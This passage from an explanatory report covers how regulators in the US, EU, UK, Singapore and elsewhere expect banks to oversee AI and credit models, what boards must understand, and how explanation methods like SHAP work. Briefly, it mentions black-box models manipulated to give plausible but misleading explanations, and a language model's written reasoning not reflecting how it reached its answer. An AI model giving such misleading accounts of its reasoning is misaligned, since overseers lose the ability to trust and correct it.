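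OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request is a formal call for comments and often comes before new guidance. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, more than seven months after the bulletin.

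Federal regulators now raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers.

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US administration's new name for AI in general, not a reference to machines cleverer than people. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests classifying a tool by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier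 than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

The framework gives directors a role again, but only an optional one. According to Morrison Foerster's (2026) summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, the board and senior management "may" set an appetite for AI risk, name accountable executives and receive information on important uses. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Even so, a bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare an answer.

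Opinions differ on whether this is enough. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), federal agencies spent the year placing AI agents outside their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

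### The European Union: human judgement as a legal duty

Article 174 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation has required human oversight of bank models since January 2014, well before generative AI. It covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. These models grade borrowers by their risk of default. If they put too many borrowers in safe grades, the bank will hold too little capital to absorb its losses.

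Article 174 requires such a bank to complement the statistical model with human judgement and oversight. People must review the grades the model assigns to find and limit errors caused by its weaknesses. They must also take account of relevant information the model does not consider, such as news that a borrower's largest customer has gone bankrupt. The bank must document how it combines the model's results with human judgement. Without this documentation, overrides can become arbitrary, and nobody can later work out whether they helped.

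Article 174 also requires that the model predict well and have no material biases, that its data represent the bank's actual borrowers, and that the bank regularly compare its outputs with outcomes. The article does not apply to a lender that calculates its capital with the regulator's standard percentages, even if the lender scores every applicant with machine learning. Article 189 covers what directors and senior managers must understand.

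The EU's AI Act will apply to many of those lenders. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the Act's high-risk list does not include car or home insurance.

The Act divides responsibilities between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

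Article 26 requires the deployer, typically the bank or insurer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk. It must tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it is also responsible for the design. Banks and insurers satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in existing financial law, which avoids a second set of reports on the same model.

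Once these provisions apply, they will be legally binding, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here, largely because the technical standards that firms need were late. A system already in use by then comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep an old credit model outside the Act for years by leaving it largely unchanged. This creates a slightly perverse incentive not to update old models, even though drift can make them less accurate.

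European applicants have some protection in the meantime. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having an employee confirm each decision therefore does little to exempt a bank from these rules if the employee always follows the score.

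### The United Kingdom: one manager's reasonable steps

British regulators instead make particular people responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they answer for. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. It is part of a wider scheme for conduct in finance, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR).

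If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager as well as the firm. To do so, it must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The law does not list which steps are sufficient, and it does not mention AI.

If a lender's chatbot wrongly tells many customers who are behind on their payments that they do not qualify for help, the lender has probably broken the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA would want to know what the manager responsible for customer service had done. The manager would have a good defence if they had commissioned tests on questions about arrears, read a sample of answers each month and withdrawn the chatbot when complaints rose, but not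 if they had relied on the vendor's sales presentation.

A case that did not involve AI shows how this works with suppliers. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, which another company in its parent's group had built and ran. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly. Among other things, he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without checking them would be in a similar position.

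The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024, sets out its expectations for models in more detail. It covers banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The board should approve the framework for managing model risk, decide how much of that risk the firm will accept and receive regular reports. The firm should also name a senior manager with overall responsibility for the framework. SS1/23 is not a rule, but that manager is subject to one, the reasonable-steps test.

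The British and American texts have diverged. SS1/23 gave the board a set of tasks two years before SR 26-2 dropped the equivalent American passage. The PRA's definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative output, such as a written assessment, so it can plausibly cover some uses of generative AI that the American agencies excluded.

The FCA has repeatedly declined to write rules specifically for AI. It told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its approach would remain technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. Its review of AI in retail finance left the Senior Managers regime unchanged, A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five official bodies that had published material relevant to British firms within 18 months, each with a different mandate and legal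 tools.

Firms liked the absence of new rules but struggled to see how the existing ones applied to untested situations. The Treasury Committee also found this unclear, and early in 2026 it recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The trade body TheCityUK reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some of its members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted any further clarification limited to clearly defined problems backed by evidence.

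On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and the trials that firms run with its help. Prickett's *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (2026) says the aim is to help firms focus on areas that need improvement. The FCA paper covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running. In November the FCA added a separate page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

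Lawyers disagree about how useful the October paper is. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026), expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October paper "shines little light" on regulatory expectations and that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers.

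The criticism is partly fair. An example of poor practice helps a manager whose firm is doing the same thing, but it does not show how much testing would have been reasonable for a different tool. More examples would not settle that either, because what is reasonable depends on the facts of each case. Managers will probably learn what counts as reasonable only when the regulator takes a case against one of them over AI, and that manager will have had less guidance than those who come later.

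### Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the board and senior management are to oversee AI risk with clear accountabilities, set a risk appetite for AI, and put policies and procedures in place.

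Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on controls over a tool's life cycle and on the skills and resources a firm needs. This order makes sense because a firm has to know which AI tools it has and who is responsible for them before it can control each one properly. It also means that a Singaporean bank could have a complete set of AI policies a year before MAS expects its testing and monitoring to match them.

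MAS consulted from November 2025 to January 2026 on a draft that proposed a twelve-month transition. The final version gives firms 24 months for the more laborious sections. In its own summary of the consultation, MAS said respondents expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, though firms were unlikely to object to guidelines that let them judge how best to comply. In March 2026 MAS published a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of 24 firms. It also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

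Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are not law, and a firm commits no offence by departing from them. But MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

Canada's banking and insurance regulator will apply Guideline E-23 from 1 May 2027. The guideline sets expectations for how federally regulated institutions manage model risk, and it expressly covers models that use AI and machine learning. Hong Kong's regulators have issued circulars specifically on generative AI. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of customer-facing uses. In November 2024, the securities regulator told licensed firms to have a person check the accuracy of output in high-risk uses, such as investment advice, before it reaches the client.

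### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who has to do what | Does it bind? | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers control orders before they reach the market; the chief executive certifies the controls yearly | Yes | July 2011 |
| US SR 26-2 | Mainly large banks validate and monitor models, but not generative AI or agents | No | April 2026 |
| EU Article 174 | Banks that use their own models for capital add human judgement and review | Yes | January 2014 |
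| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Trading firms monitor algorithms in real time and keep a kill function | Yes | January 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers design for oversight; lenders and life and health insurers assign competent people to it | Yes | December 2027 |
| UK Senior Managers regime | Named managers take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Yes | March 2016 for banks |
| UK SS1/23 | Boards approve the framework for model risk; one senior manager answers for it | Expectation | May 2024 |
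| Singapore's AI guidelines | Boards and senior managers oversee AI risk; firms control each tool through its life | Guideline | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Canada's E-23 | Banks and insurers manage model risk, including AI | Guideline | May 2027 |
| Hong Kong's circulars | People check generative AI in customer-facing and high-risk uses | Supervisory expectation | August and November 2024 |

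### Principles or detailed rules?

Most of these regimes rely on principles. They state a result, such as effective oversight or good customer outcomes, and leave the method to the firm, mainly because the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. A duty to treat customers well, for example, applied to branch clerks and then call centres, and now applies to chatbots without being rewritten. The FCA's own review concluded that the British framework offers a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system", according to the law firm HSF Kramer. By contrast, the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act depend on technical standards, and when those were late, the whole timetable slipped by sixteen months.

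Principles are also harder than rules to satisfy without real oversight. If a rule required a person to approve every loan refusal, a lender could comply by having one employee approve 400 in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds without a break. That arrangement would breach a principle that oversight must be effective, but a regulator would have to inspect it to find the breach.

The main weakness of principles is that they depend on supervisors having the time and skill to judge each firm's arrangements. A firm may not learn that its arrangements were inadequate until something has gone wrong. Large banks can pay lawyers to estimate what a regulator would consider reasonable, but small firms often cannot, and many would probably prefer a checklist. Vague duties also give a risk manager less to cite when a colleague wants to launch a tool early.

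The trading rules suggest that detailed requirements are worth having when regulators have enough experience to write them well. After years of automated trading, regulators know how it fails and how quickly, and firms can build and inspectors can test a system that sends an alert within five seconds. Nobody knows as much about how an employee should review a loan-processing agent's work, so a detailed rule on that would mostly write a guess into law. Even the AI Act, which has a reputation for detail, does not specify how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour.

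Regulators can ask firms for a list of the AI tools they use, a named owner for each, the date and result of its last test, and a tested way to switch it off. These requests would suit anything from a scoring formula to an agent, cost a small firm little, and take an inspector an afternoon to check. American agencies, however, have moved away from asking for the list. In 2011 they told banks to keep an inventory of their models, but in 2026 they only noted that most banks do.

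## What must boards and senior managers understand about the tools?

A firm can give an inspector a complete list of its AI tools, with an owner and a test date for each, even if none of its directors could explain what the most important one does. Most rules don't specify how much a director has to understand. They require "effective" oversight or "sufficient" knowledge, and a confident board will assume it already has both. European law is more specific about the models that some banks use to calculate their capital.

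### General understanding and detailed comprehension

The standard is in Article 189 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). It applies to the same banks as Article 174 and covers their *rating systems*, the models and procedures used to grade borrowers. In the version in force in June 2019, the board (or a committee it designates) and senior management must approve all material aspects of the rating process. They must also have "a general understanding" of the rating systems and "detailed comprehension" of the management reports about them.

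A director with a general understanding could describe the system to a friend. The bank enters facts about a borrower, and the model puts the borrower in one of perhaps ten grades. Each grade has an expected default rate, which helps determine how much capital the bank holds. The director also knows roughly where the system is weak, for example because its data included few start-ups. The director does not need to know the weight of each fact or how the developers estimated it.

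Detailed comprehension means being able to work with the numbers. Under Article 189, the reports must at least show how borrowers are spread across the grades, how many have moved between grades, the bank's estimates for each grade, how actual default rates compare with expected ones, and the results of stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. Suppose a report shows 5,000 borrowers in grade 4, an expected default rate of 1%, and 80 defaults during the year. A director should notice that the bank expected only 50, then ask whether other grades also did worse than expected and whether the cause is the economy or the model.

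Directors need to understand the report better than the model because the report is what they act on. They never see the code or most of the borrowers, so a misread table can lead directly to a bad decision. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing what it confirmed, and knowing more about trading software would not have prevented that.

Directors still need the general understanding, because they can't tell from a report what its writers left out. If a report doesn't mention that a model learned only from household borrowers, a director who relies on the report may not think to ask why the bank is using the model for small businesses.

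Senior managers have to know more. They need a "good understanding" of how the rating systems are designed and operate, and must make sure at all times that the systems work properly. They must also tell the board about material changes and exceptions to policy. The bank's credit risk staff must regularly brief them on the systems' performance, what needs improvement and progress in fixing earlier faults.

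Article 189 doesn't cover a chatbot or a fraud filter, but its distinction between the tool and the reports is useful for both. Other European guidelines, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, cover directors' knowledge more generally. Under these guidelines, directors should have an up-to-date understanding of the firm's business and risks, including areas they do not run themselves, because they are jointly accountable for them. A board that appoints one director with a computer science degree therefore still needs its other directors to understand the firm's AI tools.

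### Who needs to know what

A large bank may have hundreds of AI tools, and directors who try to follow them all will probably not understand any of them well. Directors need to know where the firm uses AI, which uses are material, what limits they have set on the risk, and what the firm would do if a material tool failed.

The limits have to be specific enough for the board to tell whether the firm has broken them. Examples are "no more than 3% of approved borrowers default within a year" and "no chatbot decides who qualifies for hardship relief". "Low appetite for AI risk" is too vague because it is compatible with almost anything.

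Three partners at the accounting firm Grant Thornton UK propose a similar list in *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (International Banker, 2026). They argue that directors must know what decisions a system influences, how much autonomy it has, what controls apply to it and what would make a person intervene, but do not have to become technologists. The list is sensible, though Grant Thornton sells advice to financial institutions.

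The executive responsible for a business area, such as the head of retail banking, needs to know more about each tool than the board does. In Britain, this executive may have to show that they took reasonable steps under the Senior Managers regime. The tool's owner, helped by the developers, needs the technical detail. The table shows this division of knowledge for a credit-scoring model bought from a vendor.

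| Subject | Board | Responsible executive | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which important decisions depend on the model | What it estimates, and what staff may not use it for | The exact definition of default, and the products covered |
| Data | Whether the data resemble today's customers | Which groups and periods the data cover poorly | Each source, and how the model treats missing entries |
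| Errors | What mistakes cost the firm and its customers | Which applicants the model typically misjudges | Error rates by product, score and customer group |
| Vendor | How many material tools depend on one supplier | What the contract provides on updates, audits and failures | The version in use, and test results after each update |
| Failure | How long the firm could lend without the model | Who can switch it off, and what replaces it | The steps for stopping it and restoring service |

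The row on failure is the easiest to fill in badly, because "Underwriters will assess applications manually" can sound adequate even when the lender has too few underwriters. A lender with 100,000 applications a year receives about 400 every working day. If each underwriter can assess 20 a day, the lender needs 20 underwriters, and with only five it could assess a quarter of its applications. An executive who has done this calculation can hire more people, keep an older model ready or warn the board that lending would slow down.

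The executive should also know who can switch the tool off, whether that person needs anyone's permission, and whether they have ever practised doing so. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, describes a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop an AI model that goes wrong or to report the failure. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks and benefits if they worry about this, so the 72% figure may be too high.

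Several of these questions are harder to answer when a firm buys a tool from a vendor. The Grant Thornton partners add that the firm should find out where the model came from, what infrastructure it runs on, what data it uses and how the supplier announces changes. Executives should preferably ask before signing the contract, because a failure to get answers is useful information about the vendor.

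### A loan model that is right 80% of the time

A board report might sum up a credit-scoring model in a single figure, such as "80% accuracy", but the board would learn little from it. For example, a hypothetical lender has 100,000 applicants in a year, of whom 4,000 would default if they all received loans. Its model approves 80,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 default. The 20,000 it declines include the other 2,000 who would have defaulted and 18,000 who would have repaid.

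| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 78,000 | 2,000 | 80,000 |
| Declined | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The model correctly approves 78,000 good borrowers and declines 2,000 bad ones, so it is right about 80% of the 100,000 applicants. Without a model, the lender could approve everyone and be right about 96% of them. Anyone who judged by accuracy alone would scrap the model, although it halves the number of defaults. If the lender declined 20,000 applicants at random instead, it would avoid only about 800 defaults.

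Another model could also be right 80% of the time and still be worthless. Suppose it declines 17,000 of the same applicants, but only 500 of them would have defaulted. It is right about 79,500 approvals and 500 refusals, which again makes 80,000 correct decisions. But 4.2% of the borrowers it approves default, compared with 4% of all applicants, so the lender would do better to choose borrowers at random.

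With the full table, a director can ask what the refusals cost. If a default costs the lender £5,000 after recoveries and a repaid loan earns it £400, a lender using the first model avoids £10 million of losses and gives up 18,000 × £400, or £7.2 million, of earnings, for a net gain of £2.8 million. If a repaid loan earned £600, the lender would give up £10.8 million and would be better off approving everyone, although the model's accuracy would still be 80%.

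The director can also ask who chose the cut-off. The model only estimates each applicant's chance of default, and someone at the lender decided how high that chance must be before it refuses. If *p* is the chance of default, a loan breaks even when

*p* × £5,000 = (1 − *p*) × £400,

which gives a *p* of about 7.4%. The lender makes money, on average, by lending to anyone safer than that. Suppose the 5,000 safest people it declined each had a 5% chance of default. Lending to them would earn £1.9 million from those who repaid and lose £1.25 million on those who did not, so the current cut-off costs the lender £650,000 a year. It also turns away 4,750 people who would have repaid.

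A director should ask what would happen if the lender approved another 5,000 people, but does not need to do this algebra. In this example, defaults among approved borrowers would rise from 2.5% to about 2.6%, still within a limit of 3%. The board and senior management should decide how much risk to take, but a developer may have made that decision for them if they do not ask about the cut-off.

The model's mistakes can fall more heavily on one group without changing any of the totals in the table. Suppose that 10,000 of the applicants are self-employed and that 4% of them would default, the same rate as the other applicants. The model declines 5,000 of them, including 300 who would have defaulted, and 15,000 of the other 90,000 applicants. Among applicants who would have repaid, it therefore declines 49% of the self-employed but only 15% of the others.

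The hardest figure to establish is the 18,000, because refused applicants leave no repayment records. In a real report it would be an estimate, and a director should ask what it is based on. The lender could check it by approving a random sample of the people it would otherwise decline. If it lent to 500 of them, it would expect about 50 defaults and a net cost of around £70,000, which is small compared with £7.2 million of lost earnings. But some of those people would be left with debt they cannot repay, so the lender should exclude applicants who clearly cannot afford the loan, even though the sample would then provide no evidence about them.

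### How far practice falls short

The most detailed recent account of what boards know comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA (2026) reviewed a selection of large institutions in late 2025 and reported its findings in a letter to the industry on 30 April. Boards were keenly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were "still developing the technical literacy" they needed to challenge management about AI's risks.

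Boards also relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, without looking closely enough at risks such as unpredictable behaviour or the effect on critical operations. Vendors want the sale, so they present the tasks their tools do well, and they may never have tested the tools on the bank's own customers. A director could ask for the results of the bank's own tests and, if there are none, postpone the decision until the bank has tested the tool.

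APRA also found that firms relied on testing a sample of their tools' outputs at a single point in time, although these models can change and deteriorate. Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly catch drift, bias or a failed control. When a board reads that a chatbot has been "validated", the vendor may therefore have already replaced the version that was tested. Many risk and audit departments also lacked the skills and software to assess AI, so a board could not leave the difficult questions entirely to them.

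These are a supervisor's impressions, and the letter gives no count of firms or boards, so "many" could mean a third of them or nearly all. The letter also describes large institutions, which can afford specialists. Smaller firms may have simpler tools, but their directors are unlikely to understand AI better.

APRA set two minimum expectations for boards. Directors should understand AI well enough to set the firm's direction and challenge management effectively. They should also oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with monitoring that covers suppliers and clearly defined triggers for action when a tool is not working as expected. The second expectation is more useful because an inspector can ask to see the triggers, whereas almost any board can claim to understand AI well enough.

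APRA gave executives a longer list, which includes an owner for each tool from design to retirement, an inventory of tools and uses, human involvement in high-risk decisions, staff training, and a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations. APRA said in its press release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but in the letter it warned of stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that manage AI risks poorly.

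Australia's conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, had found some of the same problems earlier. Its report *Beware the gap* (2024) examined 624 uses of AI at 23 financial firms as of December 2023. One firm used a model to predict whether customers would default, and could refuse applicants or lend them less because of their scores. About ten months after launch, a senior committee learned from an internal report that staff had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the outside platform it ran on. Important documentation was missing, and nobody could explain which facts affected an applicant's score or by how much.

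The report to the committee also described the model as "stable", but noted that the firm had only a limited ability to monitor it. A committee member who noticed both statements could have asked how the firm knew the model was stable. The firm used the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one that staff could explain. It still planned to expand its use of AI because it feared being "left behind" by competitors.

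Other firms had trouble identifying the AI they used. Some needed extra time to list their AI uses for ASIC, and one found models missing from its official register while preparing its answer. A firm that bought most of its models could not identify the technique behind some of them. It told ASIC that vendors hesitated to provide more than "standard marketing literature" because of concerns about intellectual property. Firms can still check the models they buy, as another firm did. It required proof of independent validation from each supplier, validated the model again itself and arranged to be told about changes.

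Most of the firms said that most of their models had a human in the loop, but that person's role varied. Some made the final decision, while others saw only the exceptions or tested the model from time to time. A director who is told that a model has a human in the loop should ask what that person does. ASIC adds that directors should know how far they themselves rely on AI-generated information. If a language model has summarised the board papers, a director who understands the summary in detail may still have missed a warning in the full papers.

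This evidence describes 2023, before many firms had deployed generative AI. The newest figures on understanding come from the British survey published in October 2026, in which, Wraight reports, 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. For supplier systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Outside suppliers provide more than half of the highly material systems, so firms seem to understand many of their most important tools less well than the ones they built.

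In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34% said they had a complete one, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The two surveys used different questions, so they do not show whether understanding has improved. Both also relied on firms to rate themselves and did not test directors, so a firm may claim deep knowledge because two of its data scientists have it.

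AI policies are much more common than the checks that would show a board how its tools are performing. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full 2026 questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. At firms without these checks, a director could understand every report and still not learn that a tool had deteriorated, because nobody had measured its performance.

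### What an explanation can tell a manager

Software can produce explanations of what a model did, and vendors often offer them to managers who worry about using a black box. The best short guide to their value is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which trains and advises financial supervisors. The paper distinguishes *explainability*, or how far a person can be given reasons for an output, from *interpretability*, or how far a person can understand the model's inner workings.

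Some models are interpretable from the start. A decision tree is a series of if-then rules, so a loan officer can follow an application through it. A large neural network has too many interacting parts to follow this way, so analysts apply *post hoc* methods, which examine the model's behaviour after it has produced a result.

One of the most widely used methods in British finance is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 4% chance of default and gives one applicant 10%. Two things set this applicant apart, a missed payment and high debt. With the missed payment alone, the model would estimate 6%, and with the debt alone, 5%. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

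| Order | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 2 points | 4 points |
| High debt first | 5 points | 1 point |
| Average | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

The averages add up to the six points that needed explaining, but they don't show how the two facts interact. Separately, the two facts add only three points in total, and the other three appear only when an applicant has both. SHAP splits those three equally between the facts, so a manager who reads the bottom row will not learn that half of the six points come from the combination. Ten facts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the software usually approximates the averages.

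LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes how the model treats applicants very similar to this one, but may be wrong about others.

A *counterfactual* explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. In an example from the paper, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved them at £45,000. Customers find this form easier to use than a list of percentages. However, few people can raise their income by half, and the lender may have changed its model by the time they do.

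These methods can help a manager find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. If Earnest's managers had seen a ranking of the facts that moved applicants' scores most, the default rate of the applicant's college might have stood out, and someone could have asked whether it was fair to use. For this purpose, managers and validators need what the paper calls a global explanation, which covers the model's overall behaviour. Staff who answer a customer's complaint need a local explanation of that customer's result.

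An explanation of a model's decision doesn't show that the decision is right. If software misreads a payslip, the model may refuse the applicant because of "low income", which accurately explains the refusal even though the income figure is wrong. An explanation also doesn't show what causes people to default, because a fact can change the score a great deal without being a cause of default.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list studies showing that post hoc explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its result, and that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. Researchers have also manipulated black-box models so that their explanations are plausible but misleading. An executive can ask validators to use more than one explanation method and to compare the explanations for nearly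 identical applicants. If the reasons conflict, the lender should not send them to customers.

The paper also cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A credit model may use hundreds of facts, so any explanation short enough for a manager to absorb leaves out most of the model.

Firms could avoid some of these difficulties by using simpler models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs. In the loan example, suppose that a simple scorecard also declines 20,000 people but catches 1,900 of the defaulters instead of 2,000. The firm would have 100 more defaults and turn away 100 more good customers, which would cost it £540,000 a year. Managers can weigh that sum against the value of explaining every refusal and finding faults faster. The gap in performance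 may also be close to zero, since complex models are not always more accurate.

The paper would let firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explanation if the model is clearly and significantly better. The conditions include frequent tests of whether results stay consistent, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme situations. This is a reasonable trade, but many banks seem to want the performance without the safeguards. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, which the software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored. While 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, only 18% said their banks had fully working governance for AI models.

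### Does anyone understand a large language model?

Large language models are harder to explain than credit models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe how such a model uses billions of internal numbers and picks each next word at random from the most likely candidates, so its answers vary. A bank usually doesn't know what data the developer trained the model on, and may never find out. Researchers at Anthropic have partly traced how one of the company's models turned particular inputs into answers, but that is far from understanding the model.

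Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. Newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and it often reads like a careful colleague's notes. According to the paper, this text doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. A manager who accepts it as an explanation may be more confident than one who has no explanation, without having better grounds for that confidence.

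Some people conclude from this that directors cannot meet a duty to understand these tools. If the developers cannot fully explain their model, they argue, a retired insurance executive on a bank's board certainly can't. They think regulators should either ban the tools or stop pretending that directors understand them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates comes close to a ban. Under its standards for models, a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it, and hardly any bank could honestly claim to fully understand a commercial language model.

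Managers can know how a tool behaves, where it fails and what limits its damage, even if nobody can explain its inner workings. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise complaints. Staff test it on 500 old complaints and find that it left out an important fact in 12 of them, nearly all more than ten pages long. The executive therefore has employees read complaints of more than ten pages themselves, has a sample of the other summaries checked every week, and knows that the team can go back to manual summaries within an hour. This executive understands what matters for running a complaints department, and is a better person to put in charge than an engineer who can describe the model's architecture but has not seen the test results.

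Banks already manage people on a similar basis. They can't inspect a loan officer's brain, so they train the officer, set a lending limit and review some of the decisions. The comparison is limited, because managers have a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong but not of how language models do. A model can answer a hard question about tax and then get an easy one wrong, and every copy of it may make the same mistake on the same day.

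Test results are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a chatbot answers 500 test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a chatbot that gives a million answers a year would get about 6,000 wrong. Even this estimate holds only if customers ask the sort of questions the testers chose and the vendor hasn't changed the model since the test.

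The reply is still the better argument, but it justifies using the tool only for work where the tests are informative and mistakes are easy to correct. It also depends on somebody having done the tests, so the boards that APRA found relying on vendors' presentations could not honestly have made it. The tool could summarise complaints, provided employees still decide them and keep the originals. The argument doesn't extend to deciding who gets a mortgage, because an American lender needs specific reasons for each refusal, and a good record on 500 other applications doesn't provide them. The lender could let a simpler model make the decision and supply the reasons, and use the language model to put them into a readable letter.

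## Which measurements show whether a tool still works?

A lender that uses a simple model to decide on loans and a language model to write the letters has to measure the two tools differently. It can check the loan model's scores against repayments, but someone has to read the letters to judge the language model.

Banks have had decades to develop measurements for credit models. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) give formulas for checking the default models those banks use to calculate their capital. The formulas cover how staff apply a model, whether its probabilities are right, whether it ranks borrowers correctly and whether its results are stable. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring* (2024), a British guide for organisations that build their own credit-scoring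 models, has worked examples on accuracy, stability and "discrimination", which in this field means telling good borrowers from bad ones. Unfair treatment of a group needs separate measurements, which are not on the ECB's list for default models.

### Have the inputs changed?

The quickest check compares today's applicants with the people in the data behind the model. Developers sort the original applicants into bands by score and record the share in each band. Monitoring staff later work out the same shares for recent applicants. The usual summary of the difference is the *population stability index*:

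sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

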